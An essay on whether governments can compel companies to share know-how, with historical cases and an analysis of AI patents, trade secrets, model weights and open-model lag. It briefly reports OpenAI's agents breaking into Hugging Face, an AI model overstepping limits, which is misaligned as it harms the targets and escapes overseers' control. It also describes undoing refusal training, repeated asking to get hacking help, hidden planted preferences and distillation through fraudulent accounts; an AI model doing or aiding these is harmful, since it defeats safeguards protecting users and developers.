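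The industry eventually produced a great deal of rubber. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) puts Buna S output at about 3,300 long tons by mid-1942 and 756,000 in 1945. But planners had expected 1943 to be the critical year of the war, and that year the industry made only 217,235 tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds, against a target of 596,000. Solo blames the shortfall mainly on shortages of the equipment, materials and labour that the programme had to share with the makers of aviation fuel. Field adds that most products still needed some natural rubber, and that stocks of it were at their lowest at the end of 1944.

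The plants that did best made butadiene from alcohol. Engineers abroad had already proved this process, which was simpler than starting from petroleum, and some of the American plants ran at more than double their rated capacity. Butyl did worst, with 1,373 tons produced in 1943 against a planned 60,000. Standard had invented butyl in its own laboratories but didn't settle on a working plant design and operating procedure until June 1944. A duty to share could hardly have sped this up, because Standard itself didn't yet know how to run the process at scale. The same would be true of an AI training method that its developer couldn't yet make work reliably.

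The companies and several universities also did joint research in a government-funded programme that lasted until 1956. Morris (2017), who wrote its history, concludes that it improved existing rubbers but failed to create new ones, and that competition would have been a better spur. This supports Solo's complaint about incentives, although it concerns inventing new rubbers more than transferring know-how that companies already had.

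### Penicillin

The scale-up of penicillin went better, and much of the early teaching came from people who had no product to sell. In the summer of 1941, the Oxford scientists Howard Florey and Norman Heatley travelled to the United States to look for companies that could make the drug in quantity. According to MIT Technology Review, researchers at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, learned to grow the mould throughout a tank of liquid instead of on the surface in thousands of flasks and milk bottles, as producers had been doing. They also searched for more productive strains and found the best one on a cantaloupe in a local market.

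In December 1941, just after Pearl Harbor, the heads of several companies, including Merck, Squibb, Pfizer, Lederle and Abbott, committed to mass-producing penicillin based on the Peoria research. According to NDHI's *Medical Innovation*, they made several unsuccessful starts before the War Production Board took charge in 1943. The board chose 21 companies and gave them top priority for construction materials. Mould samples, secret reports and scientists travelled between laboratories across the country. *Alexander Fleming*, a medical history article, credits this "unprecedented free exchange of technical information" with rapidly speeding up production. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to about 1,660 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945.

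It is hard to tell how much of this increase came from companies teaching one another. Pfizer had long made citric acid by fermentation, and in March 1944 it opened a large plant in Brooklyn that grew the mould in deep tanks. It agreed to let other producers use its methods. By the usual account, which flatters Pfizer, none of them matched its output or quality, and it supplied most of the penicillin that Allied troops took ashore on D-Day. If that account is right, even able companies needed more than a few months to catch up when Pfizer was willing to share its methods.

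The companies had good reasons to cooperate. The government would buy what they made and helped them get scarce equipment, and each company received results from the Peoria laboratory and the other producers. They also had little to protect, since nobody had a profitable penicillin business in 1941.

Dutch researchers worked outside this exchange. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that they developed their own production methods and put penicillin on the market in 1946, about a year after it went on general sale in the United States. They had begun under German occupation, at a company in Delft that made yeast and alcohol and so already understood fermentation. The occupation must have slowed them down, so a similar company working in peacetime without others' know-how might have been less than a year behind.

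### Xerox and merger remedies

Wartime governments could offer a company almost unlimited orders in return for its help, but peacetime regulators have more often had to rely on the threat of a lawsuit. In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, settled a monopolisation case against Xerox, the dominant maker of plain-paper copiers. The order required Xerox to license its copier patents for little or no royalty and to make know-how available to competitors.

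Xerox's share of the American market then fell steeply. People often credit the order, but competitors might have taken much of Xerox's business without it. IBM had been selling a copier since 1970, and Kodak was entering the market as the case ended. Canon had designed its own copying process to avoid Xerox's patents, and Japanese companies were soon selling small, cheap machines to customers whom Xerox had neglected. We also can't tell from market share whether these competitors learned anything from Xerox's know-how or only benefited from the patents.

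Merger remedies show more clearly how ordered teaching works. When two competitors want to merge, the FTC may require them to sell a product line to another company so that customers still have a choice. If the product is hard to make, the order often requires the seller to provide technical assistance, let the buyer hire key staff, and supply the product until the buyer can make it. The merging companies accept this because the FTC would otherwise try to block the merger. But they often complete the merger before they finish teaching, and then, unlike the seller in Arora's model, they have no final payment to lose by teaching badly.

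The FTC has twice reviewed how well these sales worked. In 1999 it looked at 37 from the early 1990s and judged 28 successful.

| What the buyer received | Sales reviewed | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| An ongoing business | 22 | 19 |
| Selected assets | 15 | 9 |

A second review, published in 2017, covered orders from 2006 to 2012. In ordinary mergers between competitors, every sale of an ongoing business succeeded, compared with about 70% of sales of more limited packages of assets.

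An ongoing business comes with its staff, suppliers and working routines, so these results are what we would expect if much of the know-how stays with people. They don't prove it, because the two kinds of sale may have involved different industries and buyers. The FTC also recorded whether the buyer became a working competitor, which depends on much more than the quality of the technical help. The 1999 review found that sellers have an incentive to look for weak buyers and that buyers often lack the information to know what they need. For complicated products such as drugs, the FTC now often appoints an independent monitor to oversee the transfer.

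### COVID-19 vaccines

In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers during the pandemic. The promise worked like a free patent licence, so it didn't include the know-how to make the vaccine.

That gap is bigger for a vaccine than for an ordinary pill. *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets* (Gurgula and Hull, 2021) points out that vaccines are biological products that need special facilities, complicated processes and experienced staff, and that companies keep much of the process secret. *On Compulsory Licensing of Trade Secrets to Safeguard Public Health* (Gurgula and McDonagh, 2025) adds that dozens of patents may cover a single biological medicine. Each patent may describe its own invention adequately without explaining how to combine them all into the finished product.

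Moderna was able to teach another company how to make its vaccine when it wanted to. In May 2020 it agreed with Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer, that Lonza would produce the vaccine's active ingredient, and Lonza was doing so within about a year. Lonza was a supplier, so teaching it gave Moderna more vaccine to sell.

AstraZeneca taught many more companies to make its vaccine. It had licensed the vaccine from Oxford University and promised to sell it without profit during the pandemic, and it relied on partners around the world to make enough. The largest was the Serum Institute of India, already the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses. It signed an agreement in June 2020 and had Indian approval for its version seven months later. Fiocruz, a Brazilian public institute that also had long experience with vaccines, took longer. It began in early 2021 by filling vials with imported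 active ingredient, and delivered its first doses made entirely in Brazil in February 2022.

The US government also arranged a transfer between two large rivals. In March 2021 Merck agreed to help make Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, and the government paid to adapt Merck's plants. Merck had given up on its own vaccines in January, so it no longer had a competing product. The arrangement was a poor test of know-how transfer, because demand for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine soon fell after regulators linked it to a rare clotting disorder.

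The World Health Organization tried to spread vaccine know-how but could not order anyone to share it. In May 2020 it opened a pool, C-TAP, to which companies could contribute patents, data and know-how. When Gurgula and Hull wrote about it in 2021, the pool had received nothing. They found this unsurprising, given the risk to the companies' secrets.

In June 2021 WHO announced a centre in South Africa that would develop an mRNA vaccine like Moderna's and teach other manufacturers to make it. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, led the technical work. Moderna declined to help, so Afrigen worked from published information with scientists from the University of the Witwatersrand and elsewhere. By February 2022 it had made its first laboratory batches. This was fast, but the company still had to scale up the process and test the vaccine on people. Afrigen had no approved product when WHO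 declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023.

International negotiators have not since agreed on anything much stronger. In June 2022 the members of the World Trade Organization made it easier to grant compulsory licences for COVID-19 vaccines, but only for patents (Levine and Sarnoff, 2023, *Compelling Trade Secret Sharing*). The European Union and WHO later discussed compelling the transfer of trade secrets, but Gurgula and McDonagh found that neither the EU's provisional agreement on compulsory licensing nor WHO's Pandemic Agreement, both from 2025, contains a way to compel such transfers.

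### Does know-how move only with a willing teacher?

| Case | What moved | Who taught | What the teacher got | Recipient | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 bomber | Drawings, tooling, staff | Boeing | More orders than it could fill | Established aircraft makers | About a year to the first deliveries |
| Synthetic rubber | Patents, formulas, operating data | Standard and the tyre companies | Costs, a fixed fee and other companies' information | Large companies did well, newcomers less so | About three years to full output |
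| Penicillin | Mould strains, methods, reports | A public laboratory, then the producers | Scarce materials and a certain buyer | Drug and fermentation companies | Two to three years to mass production |
| Xerox order | Patents and know-how | Xerox | An end to the case and low royalties | Mostly established manufacturers | Unclear |
| Merger remedies | Product lines and technical help | The merging companies | The merger | Varied | Varied |
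| AstraZeneca vaccine | The production process | AstraZeneca | More supply, without profit | Experienced vaccine makers | Seven months to approval in India |
| Afrigen vaccine | Published information | University scientists, without Moderna | Nothing from Moderna's competitors | A small biotechnology company | Eight months to laboratory batches, with no approved vaccine by May 2023 |

A capable organization can rediscover a good deal of know-how without a willing teacher, especially once it knows that the product works. The Dutch penicillin makers reached the market on their own, and Soviet engineers copied the B-29 without Boeing's help. Afrigen got as far as the laboratory stage without help from Moderna.

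The evidence better supports the narrower claim that companies teach competitors well when they have little to lose by it. Boeing had no bomber sales to lose to Douglas. Lonza didn't sell a vaccine under its own name. The Serum Institute could supply far more people in poorer countries than AstraZeneca could have alone. The rubber companies did have something to lose under the royalty formula, so they had a reason to hold back even though the government was paying their costs.

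The argument becomes circular if we call every successful teacher willing, because then nothing could count against the claim. A fair test needs a company that had an obvious reason to resist, had to teach a competitor anyway, and did it well. None of these cases clearly qualifies. I.G. Farben had a reason to resist and refused. Xerox obeyed its order, but nobody can say how much its competitors learned from it. Some sellers in merger cases probably did teach reluctantly and well, but the FTC's figures don't separate them from the willing ones.

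This is only weak evidence that forced teaching can't work. Governments have seldom tried it, and when they have, the records rarely show how well one company's engineers explained things to another's. Levine and Sarnoff, who favour compelled sharing, accept that unrecorded know-how may be much harder to compel than recorded data, both in practice and in law.

The nearest thing to a counterexample comes from the Soviet Union, which forcibly moved more than 2,000 German specialists and their families to Soviet research sites in October 1946. Among them were engineers from the aircraft-engine makers Junkers and BMW, who spent years at Kuibyshev developing a turboprop that led to the engine still used in the Tu-95 bomber. The specialists passed on a great deal, but they were effectively prisoners, and their old employers no longer had an aircraft business that their help could damage. No democratic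 government could lawfully do this to the staff of an AI company, and a company whose staff stayed at home would still have its own interests to protect.

OpenAI and Anthropic are direct competitors, so each would lose by teaching the other well. A government could try to recreate the conditions of 1942 by promising both companies more work than either could do. That work would have to outweigh their commercial sales. The government would also have to pay for what the recipient learned to do, because the rubber programme covered companies' costs and gave them no reason to adopt a competitor's better process.

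## Do frontier AI developers rely on patents or on secrecy?

Competitors may learn something from a company's patents even if the company refuses to teach them. Frontier AI developers have disclosed little through patents. According to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), OpenAI filed 27 US patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic filed seven, compared with 671 from Google and 585 from Microsoft. xAI and DeepSeek filed none on AI.

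### Choosing between a patent and a secret

Suppose a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with 20% less computing. To patent the method, the developer has to file a full description. The patent office normally publishes the description after about 18 months, unless the developer gives up the chance of patents abroad. The office often takes more than two years to decide whether to grant the patent. By then competitors may have read about the method, and the developer may have replaced it with a better one.

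The method must also be new and not obvious. In the US, an inventor can apply for a patent up to a year after publishing a paper about the invention, but in most other countries the paper rules out a patent immediately.

Enforcing the patent would be harder still. A competitor could use the method inside its own data centre and sell access to the resulting model. The patent owner would see only the model's answers, which rarely reveal how the competitor trained it. A court can order a company to disclose its records, but the patent owner first needs some factual basis for its accusation. The Wrights did not have this problem with Glenn Curtiss, because anyone could see the wing flaps on his aircraft.

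Secrecy starts at once and needs no application, but it ends when somebody else makes the same discovery or the information leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method to itself. DeepSeek released a similar model four months later with a detailed account of its training. (OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.)

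A competitor that rediscovers a secret method could even patent it. US law gives the first company a defence only if it had used the method commercially for at least a year before the application.

Secrecy is usually the better choice for a training method because outsiders can't see the method and it may soon be out of date. Secrecy can't protect a product feature that every customer can see, so patenting that feature gives away much less.

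### Can a developer patent a training method?

US law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, which include mathematical methods, and machine learning consists largely of mathematics. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether a patent's claims, the sentences that define what the patent covers, are directed to an abstract idea. If they are, the court asks whether they add something inventive that turns the idea into a patentable application.

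The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, first applied this test to machine learning patents in *Recentive v. Fox* in April 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*. The patents covered using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. The court held that a company can't patent using generic machine learning on a new kind of data without improving the machine learning itself. Repeatedly retraining the model didn't count as an improvement, because all machine learning involves it. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

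Later decisions have extended this rule. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit rejected two patents on using a neural network to check photographs of teeth. One claim required training on more than 1,000 labelled dental images, but the court treated training on relevant data as ordinary practice. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the very nature of machine learning* notes that the decision doesn't bind future panels and didn't rule out machine learning patents in general. In a March 2026 case about detecting malware, the court refused to credit improvements that the patent described but didn't claim. It sent the case back for the second step of the test, as Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026) explains.

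The patent office has become more open to patents on AI methods. In September 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, it reconsidered Google's application for a way of training one model on a series of tasks. A model that learns a second task often loses its ability at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Google's method adjusts the model's parameters to improve the second task while protecting performance on the first. The review panel agreed that the claims contained mathematics, but found them eligible because they improved how the model itself works. The office made the decision binding on its examiners and judges in November 2025, and Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, told examiners how to apply it. Google had not yet won its patent, because the claims still stood rejected as obvious.

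A developer could now obtain a patent from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) and lose it the first time it sued. *USPTO-Fed. Circ. Split Complicates Machine Learning Patents* (Kiklis, 2026) describes the USPTO and the Federal Circuit as completely at odds on which inventions are eligible for patents. Lawyers told Davis (2026), in *Even As USPTO Touts 'Open Door,' AI Faces Eligibility Hurdles*, that even USPTO approval can still be difficult to get. The Supreme Court refused two more eligibility appeals in November 2026, so it is unlikely to resolve the disagreement soon.

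*Recentive* is a bigger problem for companies that apply AI than for those that develop it. The court left room for patents on improvements such as a better way to train general models. Eligibility law makes such patents riskier, but it probably isn't the main reason OpenAI and Anthropic file so few. Google works under the same law and files many more, although it is a much larger company with many other products.

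### Why model weights fit poorly under patent and copyright law

A patent can cover a process, a machine, a manufactured article or a composition of matter. A model's weights are a list of numbers, so they fit none of these categories, though a developer can try to patent its training method or a system that uses the model. Even if the law allowed a patent on the exact weights, it would be worth very little, because a competitor could avoid the patent by changing the numbers with a small amount of further training.

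Copyright looks more promising against theft because it forbids copying a file, but it may not cover a model's weights. US copyright protects the original expression of a human author, a requirement that a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Engineers write the training code, so copyright covers the code, though not the method it carries out. The weights come from billions of automatic adjustments, and nobody chooses any particular number.

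A developer could argue that copyright covers its model's weights because its staff chose the data and designed the network, which makes the weights indirectly their work. No US court seems to have settled this. In the meantime, developers that keep their weights closed can rely on trade secrecy. A company that lets anybody download its weights has only the licence terms, which are legally stronger if copyright applies.

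### What the developers have patented

PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) examines the 69 patent families that OpenAI owned in July 2026. A family is a group of filings on the same invention. OpenAI filed 49 of the 69 itself, none before mid-2022. It acquired 16 with Rain, a chip company, and four with Rockset, a database company. OpenAI often files several families on one idea, so the 69 cover only about 35 distinct ideas.

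Most of OpenAI's own filings cover things that a customer or competitor can observe. These include ChatGPT's document editor, its video generator, and software that operates a computer by clicking on the screen. OpenAI filed for the document editor three days before launching it. One filing claims the 50% discount that OpenAI gives customers for reusing the same text.

PatentVest, which sells patent analysis, concludes that OpenAI has no patents on model architecture, pre-training recipes or alignment methods. This may be slightly too strong, since PatentVest's own table includes a group of patents on training, scaling and safety. Another OpenAI patent describes how to train a model to operate a computer, though this method is for one product rather than for building a general model. OpenAI first trains a small model on video in which people have labelled every click and keystroke. That model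 then labels a much larger collection of video, on which OpenAI trains the final model.

PatentVest may also have missed some patents, because the 18-month publication delay hides most of what OpenAI has filed since early 2025. OpenAI also published some of its most important methods in research papers, including training models with human feedback, so nobody can now patent them.

Anthropic owns about 17 patent families and filed only about one of them itself, on software that operates a computer. It bought nearly all the rest, including some that IBM originally filed. Axios reports seven applications for 2025 alone, which is hard to reconcile with about one self-filed family. Some of the seven may be follow-ups to patents that Anthropic bought, or too recent for PatentVest to have seen.

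Google patented the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Its researchers published the design in 2017, and the company obtained the patent in 2019. The original claims cover a network with two parts, one that reads the input and one that writes the output. OpenAI's GPT models use only the second part, so they may fall outside those claims, though Google has since obtained related patents. Google doesn't appear to have sued anyone over the transformer. Competitors learned the design from the research paper rather than from the patent.

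### Promises not to sue

OpenAI promised in 2024 to use its patents only defensively. The promise, as stated in *Our approach to patents* (2025), excludes anyone who threatens the company with a claim, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". Crouch (2024) notes that OpenAI defines neither harm nor defensive use. A competitor that takes OpenAI's customers might arguably be harming it. IBM made a much firmer promise in 2005, when it irrevocably agreed not to enforce 500 listed patents against open-source software.

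Google, Meta and Microsoft have joined the Open Invention Network, whose more than 4,000 members license patents to one another for open-source software (Open Invention Network, 2026). But the licence covers only a defined list of software packages, so it wouldn't protect a company that used a patented training method in its own private code.

### Counting patents

China is far ahead in number of patents. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 54,000 generative AI inventions between 2014 and 2023, including roughly 38,000 from China and 6,300 from the United States. *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) cites a Stanford report that attributes to China 74% of patents filed from 2010 to 2024 in AI as a whole.

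These figures are a poor measure of who has the most important technology. A count gives the transformer patent the same weight as a patent on the layout of a chat window. Companies also differ in how they divide inventions into patents, and many Chinese applicants seek protection only in China. DeepSeek filed no AI patents in 2025, but its published methods have influenced developers worldwide.

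A better measure of a patent's importance is whether competitors would have to stop, or spend a lot on an alternative, if the owner refused a licence. Wright-Martin's patent may have passed that test in 1917, though the courts never forced Curtiss to stop building aircraft. It is difficult to name an AI patent that clearly passes. Developers can often get the same result another way, and no frontier developer is publicly known to have withdrawn a model because of a patent.

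### What developers no longer publish

Research papers used to reveal much of what patents did not. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 included the model's size and the mixture of training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, amount of training computation, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying its most strategically valuable papers on generative AI by six months.

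The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, shows a similar change. Developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers revised their questions and added companies. The index also covers much more than training methods.

The decline has been uneven. DeepSeek and some other developers of open-weight models still publish long technical reports on architecture and training. A government that wanted to spread knowledge of these methods would get more from these reports than from any patent OpenAI or Anthropic is known to own. But the reports usually leave out the training data and most of the failed experiments.

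### Trade-secret suits

The main lawsuit between frontier developers has been xAI's against OpenAI. In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to obtain confidential information. The secrets it claimed were its source code, its methods for getting data centres running quickly, and information about its chatbot, Grok. xAI had already sued a former engineer who intended to join OpenAI.

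Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI. xAI then filed a narrower complaint about the engineer, which she dismissed in June without leave to amend. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced him to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so. She held that asking a new employee about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft.

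The case shows that a developer can do little when employees leave with what they know, unless it can connect the new employer to the use of a particular secret. The judge did not have to decide whether xAI's information was secret or how valuable it was.

A criminal case shows more clearly what Google protects. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers while planning a business in China. The files described the design of its chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. A government could order a company to hand over written secrets like these, although they concern the systems used for training rather than the training recipe.

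### Why patents may still matter

Companies that don't plan to sue may still need patents to discourage others from suing them. If IBM accused a small developer of infringing ten patents, the developer would be in a stronger position if it could accuse IBM in return. This is the most likely reason for Anthropic to buy old patents that don't describe how it builds Claude.

A company's own patents don't protect it from a patent owner that makes no products, because such an owner has nothing that could infringe them. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and a licensing company sued Amazon over a patent on processing questions in ordinary language. Amazon won because the court held the patent ineligible under the *Recentive* decision, according to Mondaq's *Natural Language Processing Patent Invalidated As Subject Matter Ineligible*. An owner whose patent claims a real technical improvement might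 do better.

Hardware patents are easier to enforce because the patent holder can buy a competitor's chip and take it apart. Courts are also less likely to see a physical circuit as an abstract idea. OpenAI acquired patents on chips that do calculations inside their memory when it bought Rain, and it has also filed its own patent application on chip packaging.

Patent litigation may increase once AI developers have large profits and their growth slows. The Wrights sued Curtiss three years after getting their patent, and the most serious demand for royalties came in 1916, when military orders were rising. Google could still enforce its transformer patent in the 2030s. Developers therefore have reason to prepare for litigation, but this doesn't show that patents are blocking them now.

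### What would a 1917-style pool of AI patents contain?

Developers have already formed something close to such a pool without government pressure. In April 2026 Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the drug company Genentech launched SAIL, the Shared AI License Foundation (2026). Members license one another's patents on foundation models, general models that companies can adapt to many tasks. SAIL is a patent pool in the same broad sense as the aircraft agreement, although Scherer doesn't use the term for it, because members pay no royalties.

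Mondaq's *SAIL Membership Agreement Explained* and Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026) describe terms that closely resemble those of the aircraft agreement.

| Term | Aircraft pool, 1917 | SAIL, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents included | Airframe patents, including later ones | Patents on foundation models and supporting software, including those acquired during membership |
| Main exclusions | Engines and instruments | Hardware, user applications, interfaces and specialised uses |
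| Payment | $200 per aircraft, mostly to two companies | $25,000 a year to the foundation |
| Past infringement | Members released one another | Members release one another |
| A member that leaves | Its patents stay in the pool | The other members keep their licences to its patents |
| Designs and know-how | Plans of finished aircraft, for a fee | No models, weights, training data or trade secrets |

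The supporting software includes tools for training, testing and controlling models.

The companies whose models competitors most want to copy would not be the largest contributors to this pool. LexisNexis estimates that IBM holds about 60.2% of the qualifying patents and Microsoft 31.7%, according to Scherer, whose publication has the same owner as LexisNexis. Anthropic holds 0.3%, although 41% of its small portfolio qualifies.

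The pool is also much smaller than its publicity suggests. SAIL advertised more than 33,000 patent families, but that is the total its members had acquired or filed since 2019, on any subject. If 41% of Anthropic's roughly 17 families qualify, or about seven, and those seven are 0.3% of the pool, then the whole pool would hold roughly 2,300. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two companies that may count patents differently.

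Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI had not joined SAIL when Scherer wrote in April. A government that copied the 1917 pool would presumably start by pressing them to join. Google would contribute the most important patents, including those on the transformer. OpenAI would contribute perhaps a few dozen inventions, but SAIL's terms would exclude many of them as product features. Nvidia's chip patents would count only if the government included hardware, and xAI might contribute nothing.

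A company that joined this larger pool could build a transformer, or use any training method the patents describe, with less fear of a lawsuit. That would help most if patent owners started enforcing their patents more aggressively. But the company would receive almost none of the knowledge that distinguishes the best developers.

A compulsory patent pool could also reduce what AI developers disclose. If a company had to share every method it patented but could keep its secrets, it would have one more reason not to apply for patents. Aircraft makers in 1917 were less able to rely on secrecy, because competitors could inspect a new wing as soon as it flew. An AI developer can use a new training method for years without disclosing it.

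## What could another party do with a developer's weights and code?

A competitor would most like to have the model weights that SAIL's members keep to themselves, and nothing in the 1917 pool resembled them. A manufacturer that received plans under the design clause still had to build the aircraft, whereas a company that receives a weights file has the finished product and can make unlimited exact copies for almost nothing.

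Someone copying a weights file doesn't need to know what any of the numbers does, and faces none of the decisions faced by the Soviets who copied the B-29. Ide and Talamàs point out that human experts can apply their tacit knowledge only in the hours they work, while a firm can apply an AI's tacit knowledge on all the computing power it can get. The aircraft, laser and dye cases show that permission and documents are often not enough. That lesson therefore doesn't apply to using an existing model, though it may well apply to building the next one.

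### What a recipient gains

With the weights, the code to run them and enough chips, a recipient could run the model much as its developer does. Users who have a model's weights can keep their data private, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July 2026.

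A recipient could also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

The same technique can remove behaviour. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and AISI says that anybody with the weights can often undo this training easily. When AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model sometimes refused hacking tasks but complied after the testers asked a few more times, so they didn't need to remove the refusals. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer, imagines the US government obtaining Claude, finding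 that it refuses military requests, and having to force Anthropic to retrain it. AISI's experience suggests that a government with the weights and some competent engineers could do much of that retraining itself. The engineers could also add behaviour that users might find hard to detect, such as a preference for the owner's products.

Finally, a recipient could distil the model into a smaller and cheaper one. Competitors already try to do this as customers, but they see only the text the developer shows them. Someone with the weights can record all of the model's reasoning and the probability it gave to every possible next word, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account.

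### What the file leaves out

Large models need a lot of hardware. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), in July 2026. The memory Kimi K3 needs depends on how precisely each parameter is stored. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory.

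| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | H200 chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.6 terabytes | 40 |
| 8 bits | 2.8 terabytes | 20 |
| 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 10 |

These are minimums, calculated from the parameter count alone. The model also needs memory for every conversation, and storing the numbers less precisely can make its answers worse. H200 servers usually hold eight chips, so even the smallest version needs two servers. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that. Serving millions of customers would take many such groups of chips.

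The recipient also needs serving software, which splits the model across chips and handles many requests together. A developer's version may depend on that developer's chips and data centres. Even open models, which are meant for others to run, sometimes perform slightly worse when outside companies serve them. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, attributes this to bugs that can be hard to notice.

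Many safeguards are also separate from the weights. A developer can monitor use, screen requests with other models and ban users, but only while it controls access. A recipient would have to build its own safeguards, apps and customer support. It would also start without the developer's users, whose corrections and feedback go into training the next model. jhallard thinks training on this feedback is one of the main ways a leading developer stays ahead.

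Even with the training code, a recipient would need the training recipe, skilled staff and far more computing power to build a successor. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. AI developers spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, so the computing needed to develop a successor would cost far more than the final training run alone.

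### How quickly would a copy lose its lead?

A copied model doesn't get worse with time, but within a year a better one may be free to download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, and found an average gap of 8 points.

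Suppose a company receives the best closed model on the day it becomes the best, and never improves it. Closed models gain about 13 points a year on Epoch's scale, an estimate based on GPT-5's score of 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.35 in April 2026. Suppose also that open models start 8 points behind and improve at the same rate.

| Months after the handover | Best closed model compared with the copy | Best open model compared with the copy |
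|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 8 points behind |
| 3 | 3 points ahead | 5 points behind |
| 6 | 6.5 points ahead | 1.5 points behind |
| 9 | 10 points ahead | 2 points ahead |
| 12 | 13 points ahead | 5 points ahead |

Open models would catch up with the copy after 8/13 of a year, or a little over seven months. Epoch's figure is shorter partly because Epoch counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The rest of the difference probably comes from models improving in jumps.

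A reasonable guess is therefore that the copy would keep its lead over free models for four to seven months. The lead could easily last longer. Epoch's 90% range for the gap is 7 to 11 points, and 11 points would take ten months to close at the same rate. Open models also do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers can't have trained on. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. An order might also cover an unreleased model, since closed developers don't always release their best ones.

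The steady rate is the weakest assumption. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading developer jumps ahead with a new approach and the others work out how to match it. A copy taken just after a jump would keep its value longer than one taken just before the others caught up. All these estimates also give the age of the closed models that today's open ones can match, which may differ from the time open models will need to match today's best closed ones.

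AISI measured the lag separately for hacking and other cyber tasks and found it was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, but only as well on long simulated attacks as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps it saw in two closed models in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index.

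How much it matters that a copied model becomes outdated depends on what the recipient wants it for. A hospital that uses a copy to summarise records loses nothing when a better model appears. A company hoping to compete with OpenAI would need a new copy every few months, so it would depend on OpenAI continuing to build better models and give them away.

### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors can get some of a model's ability without the weights. OpenAI suspected in early 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and much more detailed accusations followed in 2026. In February, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three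 Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba, in a September report covered by 93.5 The Lloyd, involved far more.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July 2026 |

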